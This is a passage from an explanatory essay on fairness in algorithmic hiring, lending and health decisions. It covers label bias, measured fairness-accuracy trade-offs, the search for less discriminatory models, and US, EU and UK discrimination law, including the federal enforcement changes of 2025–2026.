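The firm ends up with 15 fewer people labelled qualified, and its share of correct decisions about the 2,000 applicants falls from 86% to 84.5%, because 64% of the people who lost a place were labelled qualified, but only 43% of those who gained one were. These percentages are assumptions, but they fit a screener that is about equally informative for both groups. With such a screener, a borderline applicant is less likely to be labelled qualified in the group where fewer people are.

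In the earlier case, biased managers wrongly marked 200 capable people in B as unqualified. If all the other labels are right, and the screener treats these 200 like everyone else in B with that label, the original selection included only 260 of B's 500 capable applicants, or 52%. Under equal selection, the screener takes 110 of the 700 people in B labelled unqualified, including about 31 of the 200, up from about 20 in the original selection. The number of capable recruits falls from 660 to about 656, a loss of about 4 instead of 15.

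Whether the same 760 decisions favour qualified people in A or in B also depends on whether the labels are correct. If they are, equal selection gives a qualified person in B a 90% chance of a job and a qualified person in A a 71% chance. If managers mislabelled the 200, the chance in B is only 60%, still below the 71% in A.

The effect depends largely on where the screener ranks the mislabelled people. Equal selection adds 40 people from B who were labelled unqualified, and if 15 of them were capable, it would not reduce the number of capable people selected. That could happen if capable people cluster just below the old threshold. But a model that had learned the managers' bias very well might rank the mislabelled people near the bottom, and the number of capable people selected would then again fall by close to 15.

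A perfect judge of ability would face a different cost from the screener.

| Who selects | Labels | Qualified people selected originally | Under equal selection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener | Sound | 640 | 625 | 15 |
| Screener | 200 errors in B | 660 | 656 | 4 |
| Perfect judge | Sound | 760 | 680 | 80 |
| Perfect judge | 200 errors in B | 760 | 760 | 0 |

If the labels are sound, B has only 300 qualified people, so a perfect judge who must take 380 from B has to include 80 who are unqualified. If the labels are wrong, each group has 500 capable people, and the judge can fill every place with a capable person. The screener's remaining loss of 4 comes from poor prediction, since it learned from bad ratings and ranks B's applicants poorly. Better prediction would therefore remove the conflict if the labels are wrong, but make it much worse if they are sound.

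### Health cost as a label for health need

The best-known real case of a wrong label comes from US health care. Health systems run programmes with limited places that give extra care to patients with complex needs. To choose patients, some used a commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's future medical costs. Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors found in 2019 that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients who were equally ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care made white patients more likely to seek treatment, so their costs were higher.

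The algorithm was flawed because its target was cost, and low spending on a patient can mean either good health or poor access to a doctor. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this flaw. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that an ordinary validity check would have approved cost as a label, because cost reliably measures how much care people use.

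Predicting need more directly made the algorithm fairer and more accurate. Obermeyer and co-authors calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

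This case is a stronger argument for checking the label than for requiring equal outcomes. Nobody had to set a share of places for Black patients, and equal enrolment rates could have given them too many or too few places if the groups' needs differed. Someone who thinks places should go by merit, or here by need, has good reason to want the better label.

The same can happen with a hiring test. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case that the EEOC settled in 2021, when Burrows was its chair. A trucking company had rejected women as drivers because of a test, although it had no evidence that the test related to the job and many of the women had done such work before. Dropping a test like that lets the employer hire more women and more competent drivers.

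Employers usually find it harder than hospitals to get a better label. Fabris and colleagues describe several ways workplace ratings can go wrong. Managers may give better ratings to people they get on with, which hurts minority staff if most managers come from another group. Recruiters may favour "cultural fit", which tends to keep the workforce as it is. Women can lose marks for seeming self-confident, a trait employers often value in leaders. A hospital can check cost against illness, but an employer may have no second measure free of these problems.

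### Measured costs in accuracy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects. In one, a Kansas county could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, pupils likely to drop out of school in El Salvador, and US teachers raising money for classroom supplies. Three of the four came from the researchers' work with public agencies, and the other used public data.

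In each setting, the models identified a larger share of the people in need (the true positive rate) in one group than in the other. In the Kansas programme, this rate was about 50% higher for white people. The researchers used past data to set a separate threshold for each group that would equalise the rates, then tested the thresholds on later data. The disparities shrank substantially, while the share of selected people who really needed help changed by no more than one percentage point.

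This is strong evidence for equalising true positive rates in programmes of this kind, but little evidence for or against equalising selection rates. The screener in the hiring example already has equal true positive rates, so the same adjustment would leave its 14-point gap in selection rates unchanged. In the credit data of Hardt and colleagues, demographic parity cost the lender about four times as much as equal true positive rates.

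Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell little because places were limited. Near the top of a ranking, most people on either side of the threshold may need help, so moving it slightly swaps one person in need for another. They expect accuracy to fall more in programmes with more places, or where the data predict need much better for one group than for another.

Other studies have also found small losses of accuracy. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) applied fairness constraints to models on five datasets and reported stable accuracy, with changes of at most 0.06. A fall of 0.06 would still mean 120 more wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants in the hiring example.

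Fairness constraints do not always reduce disparities. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested threshold adjustments in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. The adjustment reduced the disparity in nine of the 14 cases where selection rates initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in three of the four cases where they differed by less than five. The five failures among the large gaps all reversed after either setting a minimum group size or choosing the thresholds on separate data, so they may reflect small samples and overfitting more than a real limit of the method.

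Some studies do find a trade-off. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) required models to meet four metrics at once, including demographic parity and predictive parity, with a tolerance of 0.05. Even an idealised oracle method lost accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define fairness by the routes through which sex or race affects an outcome, and conclude that fairness and usefulness are almost always in tension.

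If sex affects job performance only through experience, a predictor that ignores sex but uses experience loses no information about performance. In Plečko and Bareinboim's simplest model, an employer that also wants to remove this indirect effect of sex has to stop using experience altogether. Doing so discards information about differences among women and among men, as well as about the average difference between the sexes. They also explain why many studies of equalised odds find little loss of accuracy. A perfect predictor satisfies that metric, so a good one needs only small changes to meet it.

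An equation from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, helps to reconcile these results. It applies to models whose scores are correct on average across the whole population. For a yes-or-no outcome, miscalibration within groups and imbalance in errors between groups, suitably weighted, add up to

total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group share

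The second term is the difference between a group's share of people with a positive label and its share of people with a negative one. In the hiring example, group B makes up 37.5% of the people labelled qualified and 58.3% of the rest, a difference of 0.208. If a better model cuts the mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.10, total unfairness falls from 0.031 to 0.021. Elzayn and Goldin therefore describe accuracy and fairness as complements. But total unfairness covers only calibration and error rates, so a model with no errors would have a total of zero and still select 50% of A and 30% of B.

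Better data can also help where adjusting thresholds would only move errors from one group to another. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that a trade-off in error rates is inevitable only if nobody can improve accuracy for the worse-off group. It cites projects where researchers improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in their existing data.

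### Cofone's argument against a general trade-off

The law professor Ignacio Cofone thinks these studies mostly measure accuracy against the wrong thing. He argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025) that the output variable a model is trained to predict only stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. A hiring model may predict how similar an applicant is to people the firm hired before, while the firm wants to know who would be a good employee. A change that makes the model worse at judging similarity could make it better at finding good employees.

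He concludes that a conflict exists only if the fairness metric does not itself refer to accuracy, the output variable closely tracks the real goal, and the output variable is not biased. Detecting skin cancer from images can meet all three conditions. A biopsy provides a reliable label, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Requiring a model to flag the same share of every group would cause needless biopsies for some patients or missed cancers for others.

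Cofone's condition is too lenient on metrics that refer to accuracy. He says a metric such as equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined by error rates. But a developer can equalise error rates by levelling down, which means raising them for the group with fewer errors, and equalised odds was costly for the lender in Hardt and colleagues' data.

Random errors in labels also support his argument less than bias does. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of the people labelled qualified are capable, and so are 10% of the rest. Equal selection replaces 15 people labelled qualified with 15 from the rest, so the firm loses 15 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 12 capable people. Random errors reduce this loss but cannot turn it into a gain, whereas errors concentrated in one group can.

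His point about bias is the strongest. He applies it to tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend but are trained on arrests. Some criminologists estimate that Black suspects are on average more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, while others put the gap at 9% to 22%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tested the argument on data from COMPAS. The fairer models seemed to lose accuracy, especially for Black and Hispanic people, when measured against the recorded outcome. The researchers then used data from a follow-up study on whether each person reoffended within two years of leaving jail, and concluded that fairness adjustments sometimes don't cause the loss of accuracy that policymakers often presume. Follow-up records are only a partial check because they can also miss offences that police never discover.

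Tests with corrected labels give similar results. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites studies in which a fairness constraint raised accuracy, as measured on unbiased data. But a constraint does not reliably correct for biased labels. Under one kind of bias, training with equalised odds can recover the model that unbiased data would have produced. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) shows that this fails when the groups' true base rates differ, because the best model for unbiased data then has unequal true positive rates.

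Making the recorded base rates equal can also hide a disparity. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes research on age discrimination in hiring in which Sariola and co-authors equalised the base rates in the training data. The resulting classifiers looked fair by the usual metrics, but a disparity of 10 percentage points appeared once the researchers corrected the test labels. An employer that suspects its ratings are biased therefore needs independent evidence of who is capable.

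Cofone calls cases like skin cancer uncommon, but he does not count them. He also mentions that equal approval rates could lead to more defaults when a credit model uses reliable financial data. Lending is a large field, so the conflict may be less rare than he suggests.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Different models can predict an employer's labels equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. A second screening model might make as many mistakes as the first, but about different people. An employer can therefore sometimes narrow a gap between groups by switching models, without settling whether its labels are right.

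| | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A | 450 (400 labelled qualified) | 420 (385 labelled qualified) |
| Selected from B | 310 (240 labelled qualified) | 340 (255 labelled qualified) |
| Labelled qualified in total | 640 | 640 |
| Correct decisions | 86% | 86% |
| Gap in selection rates | 14 points | 8 points |
| Four-fifths ratio | 0.69 | 0.81 |

A firm that used the first screener could not say that accuracy required a 14-point gap. Under US law, an employer may be liable if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that serves its purpose equally well.

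The simplest search uses the randomness in training. A developer trains the same kind of model many times, with a different random seed or a different sample of the data each time. She discards the models that are not accurate enough, then picks the one with the smallest gap on data not used to train any of them. The chosen model does not have to use anyone's race or sex, although the developer needs this information to measure the gap.

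Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when a conflict between accuracy and equal selection is mathematically unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where λ is the weight the firm puts on wrong selections. If groups 1 and 2 have n₁ and n₂ members and base rates p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the higher, and there are n₊ qualified and n₋ unqualified people in total, then a rule with no gap can be at least as useful as the current model whenever U is no higher than

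U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

In the hiring example with λ = 1, the two terms in brackets are 1,000/800 = 1.25 and 1,000/1,200 = 0.83, so U* is 1 − 0.83 × 0.2 = 0.83. The screener's usefulness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, well below that limit. In theory, then, a rule exists that closes the gap without any loss of usefulness, even if the labels are sound. This limit assumes that the firm could select 1,000 people, but the conclusion also holds with 760 places. The perfect judge in the earlier table selects 380 people from each group, and 680 of the 760 are qualified, compared with 640 for the screener.

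The result refutes a firm's claim that no alternative could exist, but it doesn't provide one, because the selection rule requires knowing people's labels in advance. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reach every point that is mathematically possible.

They also found that deciding whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case efficiently. But a firm with full information about the population could efficiently find a rule very close to the best one. So this difficulty matters little if the law requires only alternatives that are noticeably better.

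Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court cannot identify a less discriminatory model from measured performance alone, and must also judge whether it is reasonable to expect that performance to last. Someone suing the firm could, for example, propose a rule that accepts exactly the qualified people in the old data and everyone in the new data. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in acceptance rates between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for judging the next applicant.

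In their experiments, the search brought modest gains. They trained 10,000 models of each type, simulated a developer choosing among up to 100 of them, and tested the chosen model on new data. On census data about income, the average gap fell by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became more useful, but logistic regression, a simpler method, became less so. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, they found no significant improvement. The simulated developer often rejected the model that later turned out to have the smallest gap, so rejecting such a model is poor evidence of bad faith.

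*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies when a firm can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. It compares the cost of training one more model with the expected benefit. If the firm values a one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000 and another model costs $50, it should stop once the expected reduction from the next model is less than 0.005 points. Since the firm can't know the true expected benefit, the paper's method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the firm could show to a court.

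In tests by Hays and colleagues on income, employment and mortgage data, the gap between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Training more than about 60 models brought almost no further gain. These numbers look more encouraging than those of Laufer and colleagues partly because they compare the best model with the worst, whereas a firm starts from a typical model. Hays and colleagues also trained on samples of only 3,000 records, and they expect models to differ less from one another when trained on the millions of records a lender may have.

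*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a randomly chosen model may be far more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of its equally accurate alternatives, so a firm that never searches among them could still discriminate much more than necessary. But searching among ordinary models is not always enough. In the Kansas programme, every model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained had a significant disparity until they changed the thresholds.

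What a search may find also depends on how an alternative is defined. Laufer and colleagues count overall accuracy, so a model could qualify by becoming less accurate for one group and more accurate for the other. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the model to be at least as accurate for each group separately, and offers a statistical test of whether any such model exists. This guards against levelling down in accuracy but leaves fewer models to choose from. Under either definition, the firm is usually best placed to search. Outsiders generally need the trained model or much of its training data, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025).

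### When the conflict is real

After a firm has corrected its labels and searched for better models, equal selection can still mean hiring fewer qualified people. This happens when the labels are valid, the groups have different base rates and places are scarce. If group B also had 500 qualified people and the screener made the same errors, it would select 450 from each group and the firm would not need to adjust its selections.

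The number of jobs determines whom equal selection harms and affects how much harm it does. If the firm could create 140 more jobs, it could hire 450 people from B instead of 310 without rejecting anyone from A. It would probably hire some weaker people, but no qualified applicant from A would lose a job to one of them. With 760 jobs, 45 qualified people from A lose their places. With only 100 jobs, a good screener might find 50 excellent people in each group, so equal selection would change who was hired without lowering the standard.

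Some people who believe in merit would object even if the total loss were small. In David Miller's view, each of the 45 has a complaint, and the firm cannot answer it by pointing out that it lost only 15 qualified people overall. But if managers mislabelled 200 capable people in B, about 41 of the 70 people who gain a place are capable too, and those 41 could have made the same complaint about the original selection. Merit then gives the firm little reason to prefer one set of decisions to the other, and some reason to replace the ratings.

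To investigate which situation it is in, the firm can give borderline applicants from both groups a work-sample test, graded by people who cannot see names or scores. If the labels are sound, about 64% of those from A and 43% of those from B should do well. With 100 people from each group, that difference would be about three standard errors. If managers mislabelled the 200, the figures would be about 64% and 59%, which are too close to distinguish with a sample of that size.

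## What discrimination law allows deployers to measure and adjust

Discrimination law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally lets an employer measure a gap between groups. It sometimes requires the employer to change a criterion that causes the gap, such as a rule against long career breaks. It mostly forbids treating applicants differently because of their race or sex, including by setting a lower threshold for one group. None of these systems requires an employer to select every group at the same rate.

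### How a disparate impact claim works in the US

The main US law against job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs*, the lower courts found that a power company had not intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company because it thought Congress cared about the consequences of hiring practices, not simply the motives. Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a claim now has three steps.

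The claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers did most of the canning while white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that this comparison was not enough, because many employers could protect themselves from such claims only by adopting quotas. An applicant would have to challenge something specific, such as the career-break rule. The 1991 law makes an exception if she shows that the parts of the employer's process cannot be separated for analysis, which might be true of a model that combines hundreds of features.

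If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice that serves its purpose with a smaller disparity.

In the earlier hiring example, selection rates of 45% and 31% among 2,000 applicants would probably be enough to show a disparity. The firm would then try to show that its scores predict performance, most likely by comparing them with managers' ratings. That comparison proves little if the ratings are biased. The applicant could point to the second screener, which made as many correct decisions with a gap in selection rates of 8 percentage points instead of 14. But she would have to find that screener herself, and the firm holds the data she would need.

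Equal overall selection rates do not protect an employer from liability. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 54% of Black candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones and argued that the final result was fair. The Supreme Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other Black candidates did not help those who had failed the test. Disparate impact law is therefore less about equal outcomes than its critics and some of its supporters suggest. Courts use unequal outcomes to identify barriers that the employer may be unable to justify.

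### Different thresholds and changed results

The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out using Hardt and colleagues' method for a hiring test in the US, whether the aim is equal true positive rates or demographic parity. The text has no exception for a score that underrates one group. An employer might argue that ranking CVs is not a "test", but adjusting the ranking by group would still treat individuals differently because of their group, which Title VII forbids.

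*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerns a less direct adjustment. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose firefighters for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself racial discrimination. An employer may do so only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a gap in results alone is not enough.

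The court added that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before anyone takes it. By the same reasoning, a firm that compares several models on old data and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups is safer legally than a firm that ranks this year's applicants and then switches models because it dislikes the result. In the second case, identifiable people lose places they had already earned under the announced rules. But *Ricci* was about an exam, and the court did not decide how far its reasoning extends to models that a firm keeps retraining.

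### The retreat of federal enforcement

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law that includes disparate impact liability. Its title uses "equality of opportunity" in a narrower sense than Rawls's, close to ignoring protected characteristics and judging people on merit.

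In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the 1978 employment guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. It also proposed a much narrower reading of each step of the disparate-impact test, but did not call the statute itself unconstitutional.

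| Step | Title VII | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The claimant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | She must show that the practice itself is responsible, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only needs to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose |
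| Alternative | The claimant shows that the employer refuses a less discriminatory practice | The alternative must work equally well, including on cost, and the employer wins if this is reasonably debatable |

On this reading, disparate impact is only a way to uncover hidden intent. The office relied partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a similar claim under the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. This reading would make the second screener almost useless to the applicant. The firm could reply that training and checking another model costs money, or that the new model's accuracy might not last, and both points are debatable.

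The reading fits poorly with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that are presumptively job related, but in *Griggs* the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. The office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That account is plausible, but the court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and based its ruling on the requirements' consequences.

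The office says in its opinion that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But it also says that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. An employer that adopts the alternative because of the smaller disparity could therefore face a claim of intentional discrimination.

The opinion does not change the law courts apply. It does not amend Title VII or end private claims, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). However, the Justice Department tells businesses that they can use aptitude tests and criminal background checks and need not fear violating Title VII simply because the results differ between groups. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC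 Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

Lending has followed the same course. Three days after the employment opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context but would still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination (*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*). Both remaining commissioners voted for the statement, and the FTC agreed to loosen some obligations in earlier settlements, including those with two car dealerships. Mondaq reports that lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

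### What happens to the four-fifths rule and the data

The four-fifths rule is in guidelines that four federal agencies adopted together. The EEOC's withdrawal of the guidelines is now before the White House. The EEOC planned to complete it in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In its summary, the EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. One of those agencies, the federal personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, NT Lakis reports.

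Withdrawing the guidelines would matter less for the four-fifths rule, which was only a rough guide, than for the rest of their contents. The guidelines also tell employers how to show that a test is valid, for example with data linking scores to important parts of the job. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation requirements for that kind of study alone and considers them far too burdensome. Without the guidelines, an employer would have less to document but would be less sure what would satisfy a judge. The National Law Review says courts may continue to use the same principles, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

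In July the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual form on which companies with at least 100 employees report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff in ten job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency says it does not need the data to enforce the law and that the data may encourage discrimination. Reporting costs employers an estimated $273 million a year.

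That form matters less for testing an AI decision system than it might seem, because it counts staff, not applicants. A separate proposal would no longer require firms to keep records that auditors can use to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. If firms stopped keeping them, auditors would have to guess people's race, sex and ethnicity. The FTC criticises this kind of guessing in lending cases, where investigators infer race from surnames and addresses and are often wrong about minorities. Neither proposal would prohibit employers from measuring their own results.

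### Private lawsuits and state rules

Private claimants can still sue under Title VII. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither the president nor an agency can repeal a law that Congress passed.

The best-known private case about AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, so a software supplier may be liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 she allowed it to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

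The collective claim relies on the federal age discrimination law. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that law out of its argument because the Constitution restricts age classifications less strictly than racial ones. A court could therefore accept the Office's whole argument about race and still hear the age claim.

States and cities can also set their own rules. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, to these systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the test was and what it did about the results. The rules do not require a particular metric, but an employer that never tested for bias will have a weaker defence.

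New York City separates measuring from acting even more clearly. Since 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have a recent independent audit and to publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.69 and still comply with the audit law, although a potential claimant could use that figure in a discrimination claim.

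### The Montgomery County admissions case

An employer or a school might choose a neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to change the racial balance, without ever looking at anyone's race. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about this, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), which concerns four selective middle-school programmes in Maryland.

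The school district once chose pupils by grades, test scores and teacher recommendations. By 2013–14, Asian American pupils were nearly half of the enrolment. A consultant's report in 2016 recommended changes because Black and Hispanic pupils were underrepresented, and the district began considering which school a pupil came from. At one programme, the Asian American share of those invited fell from 45.6% to 31.5%, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) from the Association for Education Fairness, which represents parents who sued in 2020.

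During the pandemic the district replaced this system with a lottery. Pupils enter it by scoring at or above the 85th percentile on a standard test, measured against pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. The parents calculate that to enter the science lottery, pupils at the richest schools needed a score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district, while those at the poorest needed the 60th. The policy never mentions race, but many Asian American pupils attend the richer schools.

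Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils' share of places was still at least as large as their share of applicants. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 45% to 32%. The group has suffered no disadvantage by that measure, but it gets 13 fewer of every 100 places than it did under the old policy. The Supreme Court will decide whether parents must show a shortfall against the applicant pool before a court can consider whether the district intended to discriminate.

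The Association for Education Fairness argues that the applicant-pool test protects racial groups instead of individuals, and would let a district set and meet a racial target without any inquiry into its motives. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) quotes a brief in which the school district's lawyers describe the policy as "a colorblind lottery". The district has a fair point that judging pupils against others with similar schooling can identify talent that a single cut-off misses, which is close to Rawls's idea of opportunity. But if evidence showed that the district chose the rule to admit fewer Asian American pupils, the fact that they still did well overall would not make that purpose lawful.

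After accepting the case, the court extended the deadlines for written arguments to 10 December 2026 for the parents and 19 January 2027 for the district. A win for the parents would revive their lawsuit without settling whether the lottery is lawful, but it would make it easier to challenge a public body that chooses among neutral models by looking at their effect on racial groups. The case concerns the Constitution, which does not directly bind private employers, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could also affect employment law.

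### Quotas or unnecessary barriers

The dispute over disparate impact is largely about what employers do when they fear a lawsuit. Critics think these employers hire to even out the numbers between groups. Almost every hiring criterion affects some group more than another, and the law professor Gail Heriot has offered to give $10,000 to charity if anyone can name a real job qualification that doesn't. If each gap could lead to an expensive case, eliminating the gaps is the cheapest protection. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the law puts "a racial thumb on the scales".

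The four-fifths rule gives this argument some support. Under the guidelines, agencies usually do not examine the parts of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An employer could therefore reduce its chance of a federal investigation by hiring 360 people from group B instead of 310, without asking whether its criteria make sense. Under *Teal*, such an employer could still lose in court, but many firms care more about avoiding an investigation than about winning a later case.

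Defenders answer that the law is about job requirements. Burrows, the former EEOC chair, writes that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI screens can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. The trucking company that rejected women because of an untested exam is the kind of case she means. Nobody had to prove that the company disliked women, and dropping the exam did not require a quota. A rule limited to intentional discrimination would miss many such cases, particularly those involving models, because a developer may not know which features produce a gap between groups.

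The Office of Legal Counsel supports its view of employers' incentives with court cases and legal articles, not with data on how often employers respond with quotas. Its argument is strongest when proving that a test is valid costs much more than hiring to meet a quota. One remedy is to keep requiring employers to provide that proof but make it cheaper, for example by accepting a well-designed work-sample study. The office instead presumes that the test is valid, which removes the incentive to use quotas but also most of the incentive to check the test.

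### Indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

EU directives forbid indirect discrimination in employment because of sex, race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, unless the employer can justify the practice that causes it. Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains much the same test. Employers generally cannot justify direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of the characteristic itself, though there are exceptions such as age.

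To be justified, a practice must be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable for it and goes no further than necessary. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. The European Court of Justice ruled that the store had to show that the exclusion met a real need of the business and was necessary to meet that need. Showing that a practice is convenient or helpful is not enough. A European firm that rejects everyone with a long career break would need evidence that the breaks affect performance and that a less harmful check, such as a short skills test, would not be enough.

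Neither system has a four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European court considered a British rule under which workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In the year at issue, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court doubted that this gap was large enough to suggest sex discrimination, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it lasted for years. The House of Lords later decided that the gap was large enough, but that the government had justified the rule.

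A British claimant does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group, which makes it easier to challenge an opaque model. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court ruled that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged their group, but not why. Lady Hale added that a sensible employer would monitor the effects of its practices and look for changes that remove a disparity while still achieving the practice's aim.

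### The limits of positive action

European law leaves more room than US law for helping underrepresented groups, but usually only when candidates are about equally qualified. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in areas where they were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because selectors could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex.

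EU law sets one outcome target for large listed companies. Under a 2022 directive, members of the underrepresented sex should hold at least 40% of non-executive board seats, or 33% of all board seats, by the end of June 2026. Companies that miss the target must change how they select candidates. When candidates are equally qualified, these companies must prefer the one from the underrepresented sex unless there are strong reasons not to. The directive does not require them to appoint less qualified candidates.

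The Equality Act lets British employers offer training or encouragement to a disadvantaged group. In recruitment, they may prefer a member of the group over another candidate only if the other candidate is no better qualified, the preference is proportionate, and they have no policy of always preferring the group. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equally good, then relied on this exception. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the candidates were not equally good and that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man.

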